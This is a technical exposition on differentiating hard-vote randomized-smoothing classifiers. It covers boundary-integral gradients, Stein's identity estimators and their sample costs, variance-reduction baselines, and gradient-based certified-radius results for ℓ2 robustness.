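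Physicists get the same answer by treating the derivative of a step as a Dirac delta, an idealized spike with zero width and an area of 1. Multiplying the spike by the noise density and integrating gives μ(b − x). Suh and colleagues warn that this convention doesn't fix the pathwise estimator, because it averages over random samples, and a sample would have to land exactly on the zero-width spike to register it.

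*Systematically Differentiating Parametric Discontinuities* (Bangaru, Michel and colleagues, 2021) traces the error to programs sampling an integral before they differentiate it. Its smallest example is an integral that gives the length of the part of the interval from 0 to 1 that lies to the left of t. For t between 0 and 1, the length is t, so its derivative is 1. A standard program replaces the integral with a sum over sample points, each of which contributes 1 if it lies to the left of t and 0 if not, then differentiates the sum and gets 0. The paper's programming language, Teg, treats integration as a basic operation and differentiates before it samples. The Dirac deltas produced by differentiating the jumps are then still inside an integral, where the compiler can evaluate them exactly.

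### Why a boundary of zero volume still matters

The boundary term can be nonzero even though noisy copies almost never land on the boundary. Lee, Yu and Yang (2018) show this in *Reparameterization Gradient for Non-differentiable Models* for variational inference, which approximates a complicated probability distribution by adjusting the parameters of a simpler one. Their Theorem 1 splits the gradient into a pathwise part and a sum of integrals over the boundaries between regions. They then give a one-dimensional example in which the boundary has zero volume, but the pathwise part alone gives the wrong gradient for every parameter value.

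In this example, a hidden number z comes from a standard normal distribution. A measurement comes from a normal distribution centered at 5 if z is positive and at −2 if it is not. The measurement turns out to be 0, which is much closer to −2, so it favors a negative z by a factor of about 36,000. The task is to approximate the distribution of z given this measurement by a normal curve with standard deviation 1 and an adjustable center θ. The true gradient of the objective to be maximized is

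−θ − 10.5 · φ(θ)

where φ is the standard bell curve. The pathwise part is only −θ. An optimizer that follows the true gradient moves the center to about −1.45, while one that follows the pathwise part stops at 0. The measurement affects the objective only through the size of the jump at z = 0, so the pathwise part ignores the data entirely. This error is harder to notice than a zero gradient, since the optimizer moves and converges.

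Michel, Mu and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test in *Distributions for Compositionally Differentiating Parametric Discontinuities*. They fitted a bell curve that drops to zero outside two cutoffs to a full bell curve centered at 2, over the range −10 to 10. The adjustable parameters were the center and the two cutoffs, which started at −1 and 4. With standard automatic differentiation, the center moved toward its target but the cutoffs didn't move, because their computed gradients were exactly zero. The researchers' language, Potto, takes additional samples at the cutoffs. With Potto, the cutoffs moved to the correct values of −10 and 10, and the final loss was more than a thousand times lower.

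Michel and colleagues also say that ignoring a jump is correct almost everywhere unless the jump's location depends on both a parameter and a variable of integration. They credit this result to *On Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Non-Differentiable Functions* (2020), which examines why automatic differentiation works for ReLU networks despite their corners. Jumps can't be ignored in a hard-smoothed classifier, because whether a noisy copy crosses the boundary depends on both the noise (the variable of integration) and the input or weights (the parameters).

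### The gradient with respect to the weights

Training needs the gradient of p with respect to the network's weights, which we call θ. Let m_θ(z) be the margin at a noisy input z, meaning the score of the class of interest minus the highest score among the other classes. Then f is 1 where m_θ(z) ≥ 0, and the decision boundary is the set of points where m_θ(z) = 0. The smoothed probability is the amount of noise that falls on the positive side:

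p = ∫ μ(z − x) dz, over all z with m_θ(z) ≥ 0

The weights affect p only by moving the boundary of the region of integration, as the cutoffs do in the curve-fitting test. The pathwise gradient is therefore zero for every weight in the network.

To find the true gradient, we increase one weight by a small amount δ. At a boundary point z, the margin rises from zero to about δ · ∂m_θ/∂θ. The new boundary lies where the margin is zero again. The margin changes by ‖∇_z m_θ‖ per unit of distance perpendicular to the boundary, so the boundary moves outward by

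δ · (∂m_θ/∂θ) / ‖∇_z m_θ‖

If that number is negative, the boundary moves inward. A small patch of boundary sweeps out a volume equal to its area times this distance, and the noise density at the patch determines how much probability the volume holds. Adding up all the patches and dividing by δ gives, for all weights at once,

∇_θ p = ∫ (∇_θ m_θ(z) / ‖∇_z m_θ(z)‖) · μ(z − x) dS(z), over all z with m_θ(z) = 0

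where dS is the area of a patch. The gradient with respect to the input has the same form, with ∇_z m_θ in place of ∇_θ m_θ. The fraction is then a vector of length 1 perpendicular to the boundary, so ∇p(x) adds up the directions in which the boundary faces, weighted by the noise density.

We check the formula on a network with one input and margin m(z) = wz + b, where w > 0. Its boundary is at z = −b/w, and p = Φ((x + b/w)/σ). Take w = 2, b = 1, x = 0.25 and σ = 0.5. The boundary is then at −0.5, p is 0.933, and the noise density at the boundary is 0.259. Raising b by one unit raises the margin by one unit everywhere, and the margin has slope 2, so the formula gives ∂p/∂b = 0.259/2 ≈ 0.130. The margin at the boundary changes with w at the rate z = −0.5, so the formula gives ∂p/∂w = 0.259 × (−0.5)/2 ≈ −0.065. Differentiating Φ((x + b/w)/σ) directly gives the same values.

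Doubling w and b together doubles every margin but changes no hard vote, so the derivative of p along that direction is 2 · (−0.065) + 1 · 0.130 = 0. The gradient of a hard-smoothed probability reflects only how parameter changes move the decision boundary, regardless of how confident the network is on either side of it.

The division by ‖∇_z m_θ‖ matches a two-dimensional example from Bangaru and colleagues, who consider the area of the part of a square where ax + by + c is positive. Their compiler differentiates this area with respect to c by changing to rotated coordinates, and produces a factor of 1/(a² + b²). The new coordinates also stretch lengths along the boundary by √(a² + b²), so the derivative is the length of the boundary inside the square divided by √(a² + b²). This divisor is the size of the gradient of the margin, ax + by + c. With a = 3 and b = 4, the divisor is 5, so raising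 c by 0.1 moves the line by 0.02.

The boundary integral is hard to estimate for a real classifier because it requires points on the decision boundary, while random noise gives points throughout the input space. Lee and colleagues sample the boundary efficiently when it consists of flat pieces with known equations, by drawing all coordinates but one at random and solving for the last. Teg handles flat boundaries automatically but requires the programmer to supply an invertible change of variables for other boundaries. A deep network's decision boundary is a complicated surface in thousands of dimensions, with no such description.

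### Whether p is differentiable in the weights

Zhai and colleagues state that the expected vote is "indeed differentiable" in theory, in a passage about derivatives with respect to the weights. This is false without conditions, and they give none. Suppose the classifier returns 1 if a single weight θ is at least zero and 0 otherwise, regardless of its input. Every noisy copy of the input then gets the same vote, so the expected vote p jumps from 0 to 1 at θ = 0, however much noise is added.

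The proof that p is smooth in x doesn't carry over to the weights, because it relies on moving x out of f and into the noise density. The weights can't be moved this way, since they are part of f and the noise affects only the input. *ADEV* (2022), a paper on differentiating expected values of random programs, makes the same distinction. Its example program draws a number from a normal distribution with mean θ and returns 1 if the number is at most 3. The derivative with respect to θ comes out right even though the output jumps, because the comparison no longer involves θ once the number is drawn. The paper's rule is that the output may jump as the random draw varies but not as the parameter does. The input x satisfies this rule because it can serve as the mean of the noisy copy. The weights don't, because changing them can make f's output jump on a fixed noisy copy. For the same reason,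 the Stein form gives the gradient with respect to the input but has no direct counterpart for the weights.

A ReLU unit can also cause a jump in p, though a smaller one than a classifier that ignores its input. If the margin is θ − max(z, 0), it equals θ for every negative z, so all those inputs change class at once when θ crosses zero. With x = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, about 31% of the noisy copies are negative, and p jumps from 0 to 0.31.

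If the margin at each fixed z is a continuous function of the weights, p can jump only at weights where a noisy copy has a positive probability of having a margin of exactly zero. At all other weights, almost every copy has a nonzero margin, and a small enough change in the weights does not change its vote.

Most classifiers add an adjustable constant, called a bias, to each class score, which makes the bad weights rare. With the other weights fixed, raising the bias of class c raises its margin by the same amount at every z. A random quantity can take at most countably many values with positive probability, so the margin can be exactly zero with positive probability for at most countably many values of that bias. Raising the bias also never lowers p. A function that never decreases is differentiable almost everywhere, so p is differentiable at almost every value of that bias, whatever the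 rest of the network looks like.

Even if p is continuous, it may not be differentiable everywhere. Let the margin be θ − z² for a one-dimensional z. When θ rises above zero, a new region of width 2√θ appears, and p grows in proportion to √θ, which has an infinite slope at θ = 0. The boundary formula divides by the size of the margin's slope at the edge of this region, which is 2√θ, so the result grows without limit as θ approaches zero. In d dimensions the volume of such a region grows like θ^(d/2), so p has a corner at θ = 0 when d is two and is differentiable there when d is three or more. Images have thousands of dimensions, so new regions of this shape don't make p non-differentiable, but flat areas of the margin can still cause jumps.

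The boundary formula holds if the margin is continuously differentiable near the boundary, its gradient with respect to z is nonzero there, and the noise density keeps the integral finite. A ReLU network's margin has corners, but the formula still holds if they occupy a negligible part of the boundary. The claim of Zhai and colleagues is therefore reasonable for typical weights of an ordinary network, but not for all weights.

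## Estimating the gradient from hard votes

The boundary formula gives the exact gradient of p, but it requires points on the decision boundary. For the gradient with respect to the input, the Stein form needs only ordinary noisy copies and their votes:

∇p(x) = E[ε f(x + ε)] / σ²

Its usual name is Stein's identity, after the statistician Charles Stein.

### Deriving the identity

The derivation starts from the form of p in which x appears only in the noise density:

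p(x) = ∫ f(y) μ(y − x) dy

For Gaussian noise in d dimensions, the density is

μ(z) = (2πσ²)^(−d/2) · exp(−‖z‖²/(2σ²))

With z = y − x, only the exponent depends on x, and its gradient with respect to x is (y − x)/σ². By the chain rule,

∇ₓ μ(y − x) = ((y − x)/σ²) · μ(y − x)

We substitute this into the integral and write ε for y − x. The integral becomes the average of f(x + ε) · ε/σ², which is Stein's identity. *Lecture 14* (2019), a set of course notes on certified defenses, gives the same derivation for any measurable f, which includes every practical classifier. The notes don't prove that p is differentiable, but Theorem 1 of *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* does.

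In the step example at x = 0.25, the average of ε f(x + ε) is the integral of ε μ(ε) from −0.25 to infinity. Since ε μ(ε) is the derivative of −σ² μ(ε), this integral equals σ² μ(0.25). Dividing by σ² gives the boundary term, μ(0.25) = 0.704, so we can compute this term from the identity without locating the boundary.

The identity works because the noise averages to zero over all copies, but not over the copies that receive a particular label. In the example, the average noise is 0.255 for copies labeled 1 and −0.571 for copies labeled 0. The gradient of a label's vote share points from the average noise of the copies without that label toward the average noise of the copies with it.

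### The estimator, step by step

To estimate the gradient of class c's smoothed probability:

1. Draw n noise vectors ε₁, …, εₙ.
2. Run the base classifier on each x + εᵢ, and set vᵢ to 1 if it returns class c and to 0 otherwise.
3. Multiply each noise vector by its vote, average the results and divide by σ².

As a formula, the Stein estimator is

ĝ = (v₁ε₁ + v₂ε₂ + … + vₙεₙ) / (nσ²)

The estimator's average over the random draws is exactly ∇p(x). For the loss −log p(x), the gradient is −∇p(x)/p(x). Salman and colleagues point out that the estimator saves time and memory because the program doesn't have to store the network's intermediate values for a backward pass.

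Suh and colleagues call this estimator zeroth-order because it uses only function values. They note that in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, it is called REINFORCE or the score-function estimator.

Petersen, Borgelt and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizing Stochastic Smoothing for Differentiation and Gradient Estimation*, extend the formula to other noise distributions by replacing ε/σ² with the gradient of −log μ(ε). For Laplace noise, this gradient depends only on the sign of each coordinate, so every draw contributes a vector of the same length. Their proof requires an absolutely continuous density, which rules out uniform noise because its density jumps at the edges. (Their remark on Gaussian noise prints ε/σ where the correct factor is ε/σ².)

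### How many votes the gradient needs

In one dimension, the estimator needs few votes. In the step example, 100 votes are enough to estimate the slope of 0.704 with a standard error of 0.125. But a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, and each adds noise to the estimate.

The sample counts below are our own calculation, not published results. One term of the average, vε/σ², has squared length ‖ε‖²/σ⁴ if the vote is 1 and zero otherwise. In high dimensions ‖ε‖² is nearly constant, at about dσ², so the average squared length of one term is about d·p/σ². The true gradient is at most φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ long, and it reaches that length only if the decision boundary is flat. Averaging n independent terms divides the squared length of the noise by n, so the noise is as long as the longest possible gradient when

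n = d·p / φ(Φ⁻¹(p))²

The noise level σ cancels. For d = 3,072 and p = 0.8, φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) is 0.280 and n is about 31,000. With that many votes, the estimate is typically at an angle of about 45 degrees to the true gradient. For a 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet picture, which has 150,528 numbers, n is about 1.5 million. These are best cases, because a gradient half as long needs four times as many votes.

Suh and colleagues give a bound of the same form in their Lemma 3.10. For a single decision with outputs between 0 and 1, the estimator's variance is at most d/(nσ²), however steep f is.

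Salman and colleagues tried the estimator in an attack on smoothed classifiers and found it "quite weak". They suspected high variance but did not test that explanation. The calculation supports it. Their evaluations used at most 128 noise samples per gradient. At p = 0.8, even if the true gradient is as long as possible, the noise in an average of 128 terms is about 16 times as long, and the estimate points about 86 degrees away from the gradient. A step in the estimated direction therefore advances only about 6% of its length along the true gradient. Their attack averaged soft scores rather than votes, but at the same p this shortens the noise by at most 11%. The weak result is therefore evidence against using the estimator with few samples, but it does not cast doubt on the identity.

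Mohapatra and colleagues also find that the number of samples must grow in proportion to d. They estimate that CIFAR-10 needs 10 billion samples and ImageNet nearly a trillion. Their target is much stricter than noise equal to signal, because they want a useful estimate of the whole gradient with high confidence.

### Baselines, mirrored noise and evenly spread samples

Subtracting a constant, called a baseline, from every vote before multiplying by the noise leaves the estimator's average unchanged, because the noise averages to zero. A baseline can greatly reduce the variance, because without one the estimate for a class with p = 0.99 adds up almost every noise vector at full length and depends on them canceling. The best constant is very close to p, and using it reduces the squared noise of one term from d·p/σ² to d·p(1 − p)/σ².

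The table gives the number of votes at which the noise is as large as the longest possible gradient, for d = 3,072. We calculated these counts ourselves, too.

| Baseline | Squared noise of one term | Votes at p = 0.8 | Votes at p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | d·p/σ² | 31,000 | 4.3 million |
| ½ | d/(4σ²) | 9,800 | 1.1 million |
| f(x), if it is 1 | d(1 − p)/σ² | 7,800 | 43,000 |
| p | d·p(1 − p)/σ² | 6,300 | 43,000 |

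In practice p is unknown, so the vote share p̂ replaces it. Using the same votes for p̂ and for the gradient shrinks the estimate slightly, by a factor of 1 − 1/n. A leave-one-out baseline avoids this by subtracting the average of the other votes from each vote. If the votes are unanimous, both versions give exactly zero, whereas the estimator without a baseline gives only noise.

Petersen and colleagues compared these choices on sorting and on finding shortest paths, where the outputs are 0s and 1s that jump as the inputs change. The leave-one-out baseline consistently gave the lowest variance. Using f(x), the value at the unperturbed input, was sometimes better than using no baseline and sometimes worse. For hard votes, this baseline has no effect when f(x) is 0, and it can increase the variance when f(x) is 1 but p is below one half.

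Another technique is mirrored noise, which uses each noise vector together with its negative. A pair of runs then contributes

ε (f(x + ε) − f(x − ε)) / (2σ²)

which is zero unless the two votes differ. With a flat boundary and p = 0.8, this needs about 7,800 runs of the classifier, against 31,000 for plain sampling. If the two votes in a pair were independent, it would need 6,300, the same as the baseline p. Adding a constant baseline to mirrored noise has no effect, because the constant cancels within each pair. This fits the experiments of Petersen and colleagues, in which mirrored noise improved plain random sampling without a leave-one-out baseline but otherwise made the estimates worse.

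The best results came from spreading the samples evenly, by dividing the space of noise values into a grid of equally likely cells and drawing one random point from each. With k intervals in each of d dimensions, the grid has kᵈ cells, so even two intervals per dimension would require 2³⁰⁷² samples for a CIFAR-10 image. Latin hypercube sampling, which covers each interval of each dimension once, works with any number of samples and usually gave the second-best results. However, these tests involved far fewer dimensions than an image has, so they don't show how much even spreading would help an image classifier.

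### Estimating only the gradient's length

Some certificates use the length of ∇p but not its direction, and the length can take far fewer votes to estimate. Noise inflates the length of ĝ, so it can't be used directly as the estimate. In the CIFAR-10 example with p = 0.8, 10,000 votes and no baseline, the squared length of ĝ averages about four times the largest possible true value.

Levine and colleagues avoid this bias by pairing independent noise vectors ε and ε′:

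‖∇p(x)‖² = E[(ε f(x + ε)) · (ε′ f(x + ε′))] / σ⁴

The two factors are independent, so the average of their dot product is the dot product of their averages. Both averages equal σ²∇p(x), so the result is the squared length of that vector. The random parts of the two factors cancel on average, whereas they would add up if one factor were multiplied by itself.

With m pairs, their Theorem 2 bounds the error in the average dot product, before the division by σ⁴, by

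4σ² √(d · ln(1/η) / m)

except with probability η. Keeping this error fixed requires m to grow in proportion to d. (Their text asks for a lower bound on the length at this point, but their certificate shrinks as the gradient grows, so it needs the upper bound that the theorem provides.) Even for handwritten digits reduced to 7 by 7 pixels, the gradient information did not significantly enlarge the certificates until they used 10 million samples per image.

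Mohapatra and colleagues use the samples more efficiently. They subtract ½ from each vote, split the samples into two groups, average the products of noise and vote within each group, and take the dot product of the two averages. This pairs every sample in one group with every sample in the other, so two groups of 1,000 produce a million pairs, compared with 1,000 if each sample is paired with only one other. The part of the error that grows with dimension is then proportional to √d/n, so the number of samples needs to grow only with √d.

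We calculated the required samples from the published bounds for inputs the size of CIFAR-10 images, using p = 0.8, a failure probability of 0.001, and an allowed error equal to the largest possible squared gradient. Separate pairing needs about 55 million pairs, while the two-group method needs about 1,400 samples per group. The 1,400 figure includes only the error term that depends on d, so the full bound is somewhat looser.

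The two-group method reduces the number of samples needed to estimate the gradient's ℓ2 length, but estimating the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries still requires a number of samples proportional to d. Attacks also need the gradient's direction, which the method does not provide.

### Gaussian dipole smoothing

Levine and colleagues also designed a method that uses the positions of the votes without estimating a gradient. Gaussian dipole smoothing runs the base classifier on x + ε and x − ε for every noise vector ε. It then estimates two proportions for the winning class:

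- s, the probability that both copies vote for it
- t, the probability that x + ε votes for it and x − ε does not

Together they give p = s + t. Theorem 3 proves that at distance r from x, the smoothed probability is still at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(t) − r/σ) + Φ(Φ⁻¹((1 + s)/2) − r/σ) − Φ(Φ⁻¹((1 − s)/2) − r/σ)

The certified radius is the distance at which this expression falls to one half. It can exceed the standard radius when many losing copies lie on opposite sides of x, because a perturbation that moves x toward some of them moves it away from the others.

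Suppose p = 0.8 and we know both proportions exactly. With a flat boundary, two opposite copies cannot both lose, so s = 0.6 and t = 0.2, and the formula gives the standard radius of 0.84σ. If opposite votes are independent, s = 0.64 and t = 0.16, and the radius is 0.90σ. If they always agree, s = 0.8 and t = 0, and the radius is 1.27σ.

Both s and t are proportions, so the number of samples needed to bound them does not depend on d. But for the same number of runs, the method uses half as many independent noise vectors, and it must split the permitted risk of error between two bounds. For an ImageNet image on which all votes agree, with σ = 0.5 and 100,000 samples, it certifies a radius of 1.89, compared with 1.91 for the standard method. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Levine and colleagues report modest gains, particularly with a million samples, and mostly for images whose certified radii were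 small.

### Mixing the pathwise and Stein estimators

Many functions are smooth in most places and jump in a few. For these, the pathwise estimator is often less noisy, but only the Stein estimator is correct on average. A mixed estimator combines them with a weight α between 0 and 1:

α · (pathwise estimate) + (1 − α) · (Stein estimate)

Setting α from the measured variances alone fails near jumps, and it can also fail when f is continuous but very steep. Suppose we replace the jump in the step example with a ramp of width 0.001. The pathwise estimator is now correct on average, but the slope of f is 1,000 on the ramp and zero elsewhere, and each noisy copy has only about a 0.0007 chance of landing on the ramp. In 93% of batches of 100 copies, every sampled slope is zero, so the measured variance is zero too. Suh and colleagues call this "empirical bias".

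Their own rule chooses α to minimize the measured variance while keeping e + αB ≤ γ, where B is the distance between the two estimates, e is the radius of a confidence region around the Stein estimate, and γ is the error the user will tolerate. If e is larger than γ, the rule sets α to zero and uses only the Stein estimate. In a task of throwing a ball past a wall, the pathwise estimator stalled where the objective was flat. The Stein and mixed estimators both found the optimum, and the mixed one had lower variance.

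This rule does not help with hard votes. Their pathwise estimate is always zero, so mixing it with the Stein estimate can shorten the Stein estimate but not change its direction.

*Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Onoda, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments and found that γ had to be tuned separately for each task, with values from 0.005 to 100 million. With only 10 samples, the confidence region became so wide that the rule discarded the pathwise estimate even where it was useful.

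Their replacement compares the variance of the sampled gradients with the variance of the function values. If a smooth function's values vary widely under noise, its gradients are usually large or vary too. Values that vary while the gradients stay small and nearly constant suggest a jump or a very steep slope, so the method then uses only the Stein estimate. Otherwise it weights the two estimates by their measured variances. One setting worked for all the repeated tasks. When hard votes are not unanimous, this test would correctly select the Stein estimator, because the votes vary while every sampled gradient is zero.

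Onoda and colleagues also tested three standard simulated-robot tasks, two of them with contacts 10 and 50 times stiffer than usual. The rule with γ did no better than weighting by variance alone. Choosing the weights separately for each time step and action gave the best results on the two stiffened tasks. They conclude that variance, rather than bias, is usually the main obstacle on such benchmarks. The pathwise estimator misses the entire gradient of hard votes, so that conclusion does not extend to them.

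### Why input noise gives no weight gradients

Stein's identity for input noise generally gives no gradient with respect to the weights, because they do not appear in the noise density. It does give one when changing a weight has the same effect as shifting the input. In the one-input network with margin wz + b, raising b by wδ changes the votes just as moving x by δ does. The slope with respect to b is therefore the input slope divided by w, or 0.259/2 = 0.130, which matches the boundary formula. Changing most weights in a deep network moves the boundary by different amounts in different places. The input gradient contains only d numbers, which describe how p changes when the whole boundary shifts together, so it can't determine the effects of millions of weights.

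One alternative is to add noise to the weights themselves. If η is a vector of independent standard normal draws, one for each weight, and τ sets the noise level, then

∇_θ E[f_{θ+τη}(x)] = E[η f_{θ+τη}(x)] / τ

Onoda and colleagues add this kind of noise to the parameters of a control policy. This method gives a valid weight gradient for hard votes, but the dimension in the formula for the number of runs needed is now the number of weights. At p = 0.8, with the best baseline, a network with a million weights would need about two million runs per training example before the noise in the gradient estimate fell to the length of the longest possible gradient. The gradient is also for a different model, which averages the votes of many slightly different networks.

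Adding the noise to the class scores takes much less computation. The program perturbs the scores u(x), picks the highest, and uses the Stein estimator to find how the probability of each label changes with the scores. Ordinary backpropagation then carries this gradient from the scores to the weights, since the scores are continuous and differentiable almost everywhere. With 10 classes, the same calculation gives about 20 noise draws instead of thousands, and the program can make these draws without rerunning the network.

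Petersen and colleagues trained networks in a similar way. In one experiment, a network took a video game map as input and predicted the difficulty of crossing each square of a 12 by 12 grid. A standard algorithm then found the path with the lowest total difficulty. To train the network, the researchers added noise to the predicted difficulties, estimated the gradient from the resulting paths and backpropagated it into the network. The paths were exactly right on more than 90% of maps with 100 noise samples, and on 96.6% with 10,000 samples in the best setting.

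For a classifier, however, noise on the scores changes the function that training optimizes. Suppose the margin in the step example is z, and Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.5 is added to both the margin and the input. The two noises combine into one with standard deviation 0.707, so at x = 0.25 the smoothed probability falls from 0.691 to 0.638 and its slope from 0.704 to 0.530. A noisy copy near the boundary now contributes a probability that depends on its margin, rather than a full vote for one class. If the noise on the scores follows a standard Gumbel distribution instead, these probabilities are exactly the softmax outputs, so averaging them over the input noise gives soft smoothing.

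## What can be proved from the gradient of a hard-smoothed classifier

Theorems about the gradient of p can be proved even though hard votes prevent a program from computing it by backpropagation. The proofs concern the exact probability p, which is infinitely differentiable under Gaussian noise. They don't require differentiating the base classifier f, because Stein's identity expresses the gradient of p using only the values of f. Sampling is used only at the end, when a lower bound computed from the votes replaces p.

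### The Lipschitz proof of the certified radius

Cohen and colleagues proved their radius with the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a theorem about statistical tests. Salman and colleagues give a shorter proof in an appendix, based on the gradient. It shows that Φ⁻¹(p(x)) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, for any base function with values between 0 and 1. Their proof assumes σ = 1, and the version below allows any σ.

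Let u be a direction, meaning a vector of length 1. The slope of Φ⁻¹ at p is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), so by the chain rule the slope of Φ⁻¹(p(x)) along u is

(u · ∇p(x)) / φ(Φ⁻¹(p(x)))

We need to show that this is at most 1/σ. Stein's identity turns the numerator into an average over the noise:

u · ∇p(x) = E[(u · ε) f(x + ε)] / σ²

How large can this average be if we know only p? The base function gives each noise vector a value from 0 to 1, and these values must average to p. The average of (u · ε) f is largest if f gives the value 1 to the noise vectors with the largest u · ε, continues until the average value reaches p, and gives 0 to the rest. The worst case is therefore a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary:

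f(x + ε) = 1 where u · ε ≥ −σ Φ⁻¹(p), and 0 elsewhere

Salman and colleagues prove this by an exchange argument. Any other f with the same p is above 0 somewhere outside the half-space and below 1 somewhere inside it. Moving value from outside to inside can keep p unchanged while raising the average, so no other f can attain the maximum.

For the half-space, the average of (u · ε) f is σ φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), since u · ε is a single normal draw with standard deviation σ. Dividing by σ² gives

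u · ∇p(x) ≤ φ(Φ⁻¹(p(x))) / σ

and dividing by φ(Φ⁻¹(p(x))) gives the limit of 1/σ. If p is exactly 0 or 1, Φ⁻¹(p) is infinite, but then f is constant apart from a set of zero volume, and p is the same everywhere.

The certified radius follows from applying this limit to two classes. As x moves a distance r, Φ⁻¹(p_A) falls by at most r/σ and Φ⁻¹(p_B) rises by at most r/σ. The gap between them therefore closes at a rate of at most 2/σ, and the runner-up can't catch up before

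R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Every other class starts further behind and obeys the same speed limit.

In the step example, f is a half-space, so the radius of 0.25 at x = 0.25 equals the true distance to the boundary. In the strip example, where f is 1 only between −0.2 and 0.2, the certificate is much too conservative. At the center of the strip, class 0 has a probability of 0.689, which gives a radius of 0.247, but the smoothed label is 0 everywhere, so no perturbation can change it. The proof uses only the value of p at x, so the radius must also hold for a half-space with the same value there.

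The transformation Φ⁻¹ matters most for confident predictions. Salman and colleagues also prove a simpler bound on the slope of p itself, √(2/π)/σ. This is twice as large as necessary because the proof uses only that f is at most 1 in absolute value. For f between 0 and 1, the slope is at most 1/(σ√(2π)), or 0.80 at σ = 0.5. At x = 1 in the step example, p is 0.977. Falling at a rate of 0.80, p would reach one half after a distance of 0.60, whereas the bound on Φ⁻¹(p) gives the true distance of 1. Even at p = 1, the tightened slope bound certifies a radius of only 1.25σ, while the radius from Φ⁻¹ grows without limit as p approaches 1.

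The proof requires only that f lie between 0 and 1, so it also covers soft scores. *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* states the theorem in this form. The formula is the same for soft smoothing, but the sampled scores require different confidence bounds.

No such bound holds for the smoothed label g or the vote share, because both jump.

### Using the gradient at the input

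A half-space has the longest gradient possible for its value of p. If the gradient at x is shorter, f can't be a half-space, and the radius should increase. Levine et al. and Mohapatra et al. independently calculated the increase in 2020 and arrived at the same ℓ2 certificate.

Moving x by a distance r along u changes the probability of each noisy input. We can therefore write the new smoothed probability as a reweighted average of the old votes:

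p(x + ru) = E[f(x + ε) · exp(rz/σ − r²/(2σ²))], with z = (u · ε)/σ

Votes ahead of x in the direction of movement gain weight, and votes behind it lose weight. The worst f for a given p equals 1 where the weights are lowest. If p is the only constraint, that region is again a half-space.

Knowing the gradient adds a constraint on the average of z · f. Lagrange multipliers then show that the worst f is 1 wherever the exponential weight lies below some straight line in z, and 0 elsewhere. A straight line can cross an exponential curve at most twice, so f is 1 in a slab between two parallel boundaries. Levine and colleagues call this a "sandwich", with x in a slab of the winning class between two losing regions.

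The most dangerous direction is opposite to the gradient. Measured in that direction in units of σ, the slab runs from a to b, where

Φ(b) − Φ(a) = p,  φ(b) − φ(a) = σ‖∇p(x)‖

The certified radius r is the distance at which the probability inside the slab falls to one half:

Φ(b − r/σ) − Φ(a − r/σ) = ½

(In *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, the equation for the gradient has the opposite sign, which would give the wrong radius.)

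If the gradient has its maximum norm, a is minus infinity, the slab becomes a half-space and the radius is the ordinary one. If the gradient is zero, x is midway across the slab and the losing probability is split equally between the two sides. As in dipole smoothing, a perturbation can't approach both losing regions at once, so the radius is close to the ordinary radius for a classifier with half the losing probability.

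At p = 0.6, the ordinary radius is 0.253σ. With a zero gradient, the losing probability on each side is 0.2, so it makes sense to compare the new radius with the ordinary radius at p = 0.8, which is 0.842σ. Levine and colleagues describe the new radius as "slightly below" this value, but solving their equations gives 0.68σ, about a fifth lower. The new radius is smaller because some noisy copies still land in the losing region behind x. We calculated the other values in the table from the same equations.

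| p | Ordinary radius | Radius with zero gradient | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.03σ | 0.22σ | 0.19σ |
| 0.6 | 0.25σ | 0.68σ | 0.43σ |
| 0.8 | 0.84σ | 1.27σ | 0.43σ |
| 0.9 | 1.28σ | 1.64σ | 0.36σ |
| 0.99 | 2.33σ | 2.58σ | 0.25σ |

The gain is at most about 0.46σ, near p = 0.69. The strip example is close to this peak because, at its center, the gradient is zero and class 0 has a probability of 0.689. Using the gradient raises the radius there from 0.247 to 0.476, although the true safe distance is infinite. A gradient that is short but not zero helps less. At p = 0.8, a gradient half as long as the maximum gives a radius of 1.01σ.

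### Why the ℓ2 result is negative

Levine and colleagues call these gains a negative result because their bound is tight. For every possible pair of p and gradient length, some slab classifier changes its label at the certified distance, so no proof can certify a larger ℓ2 radius from those two numbers alone. Knowing the gradient's direction doesn't help, since an attacker can always move directly against it. Any improvement needs other information about where the votes fall.

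They also conclude that smoothing can't approximate every Lipschitz function. Φ⁻¹(p) is always Lipschitz with constant 1/σ, but its curvature is also limited. If its slope reaches 1/σ at any point, f must be a half-space, and the slope is then 1/σ everywhere. A function that rises with slope 1/σ and then levels off is Lipschitz, but no base classifier produces it.

The experiments agree with the theory. They used 100 million samples per certificate on the Swiss Roll, a standard two-dimensional dataset with two intertwined classes. The ordinary radii of the two classes already nearly touched in many places along the decision boundary, which left little room for improvement. The radii grew noticeably only for the class that the other surrounded on several sides, most clearly near the middle of that class, where its probability peaks and the gradient is small.

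On handwritten digits, the certified radius increased mostly for images whose ordinary radius was small. The gains were smaller at a noise level of 0.12 than at 0.25, because less noise pushes p toward 1, where the gradient adds little. Some radii decreased, because the certificate must split the permitted risk of error between its bounds on p and on the gradient's length. With too few samples, the looser bound on p reduces the radius more than the gradient increases it. Because the certificate needs so many samples, Levine and colleagues tested it only on small inputs.

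With many classes, a certificate that uses class gradients must compare the top class with every other class. The third-ranked class may have a larger gradient than the runner-up, so its probability could rise faster. The certificate may not be tight, because the worst cases for different classes might not be able to occur together.

### Larger gains for other norms

Mohapatra and colleagues reach a more optimistic conclusion from the same mathematics because they consider the whole safe region, not only the largest ball inside it. They define this region as all perturbations that leave the label unchanged for every smoothed classifier consistent with the measurements at x. If only p is measured, the region is a ball. Adding the gradient makes it extend furthest in the gradient's direction and least in the opposite one. The ℓ2 radius depends only on the shortest extent, so it hardly reflects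 the added volume.

For a linear classifier, the gradient has the largest possible norm, so knowing it doesn't improve the ℓ2 radius. But only one base function is consistent with that gradient, so p is known everywhere, and the certified region is exactly the half-space on the correct side of the boundary.

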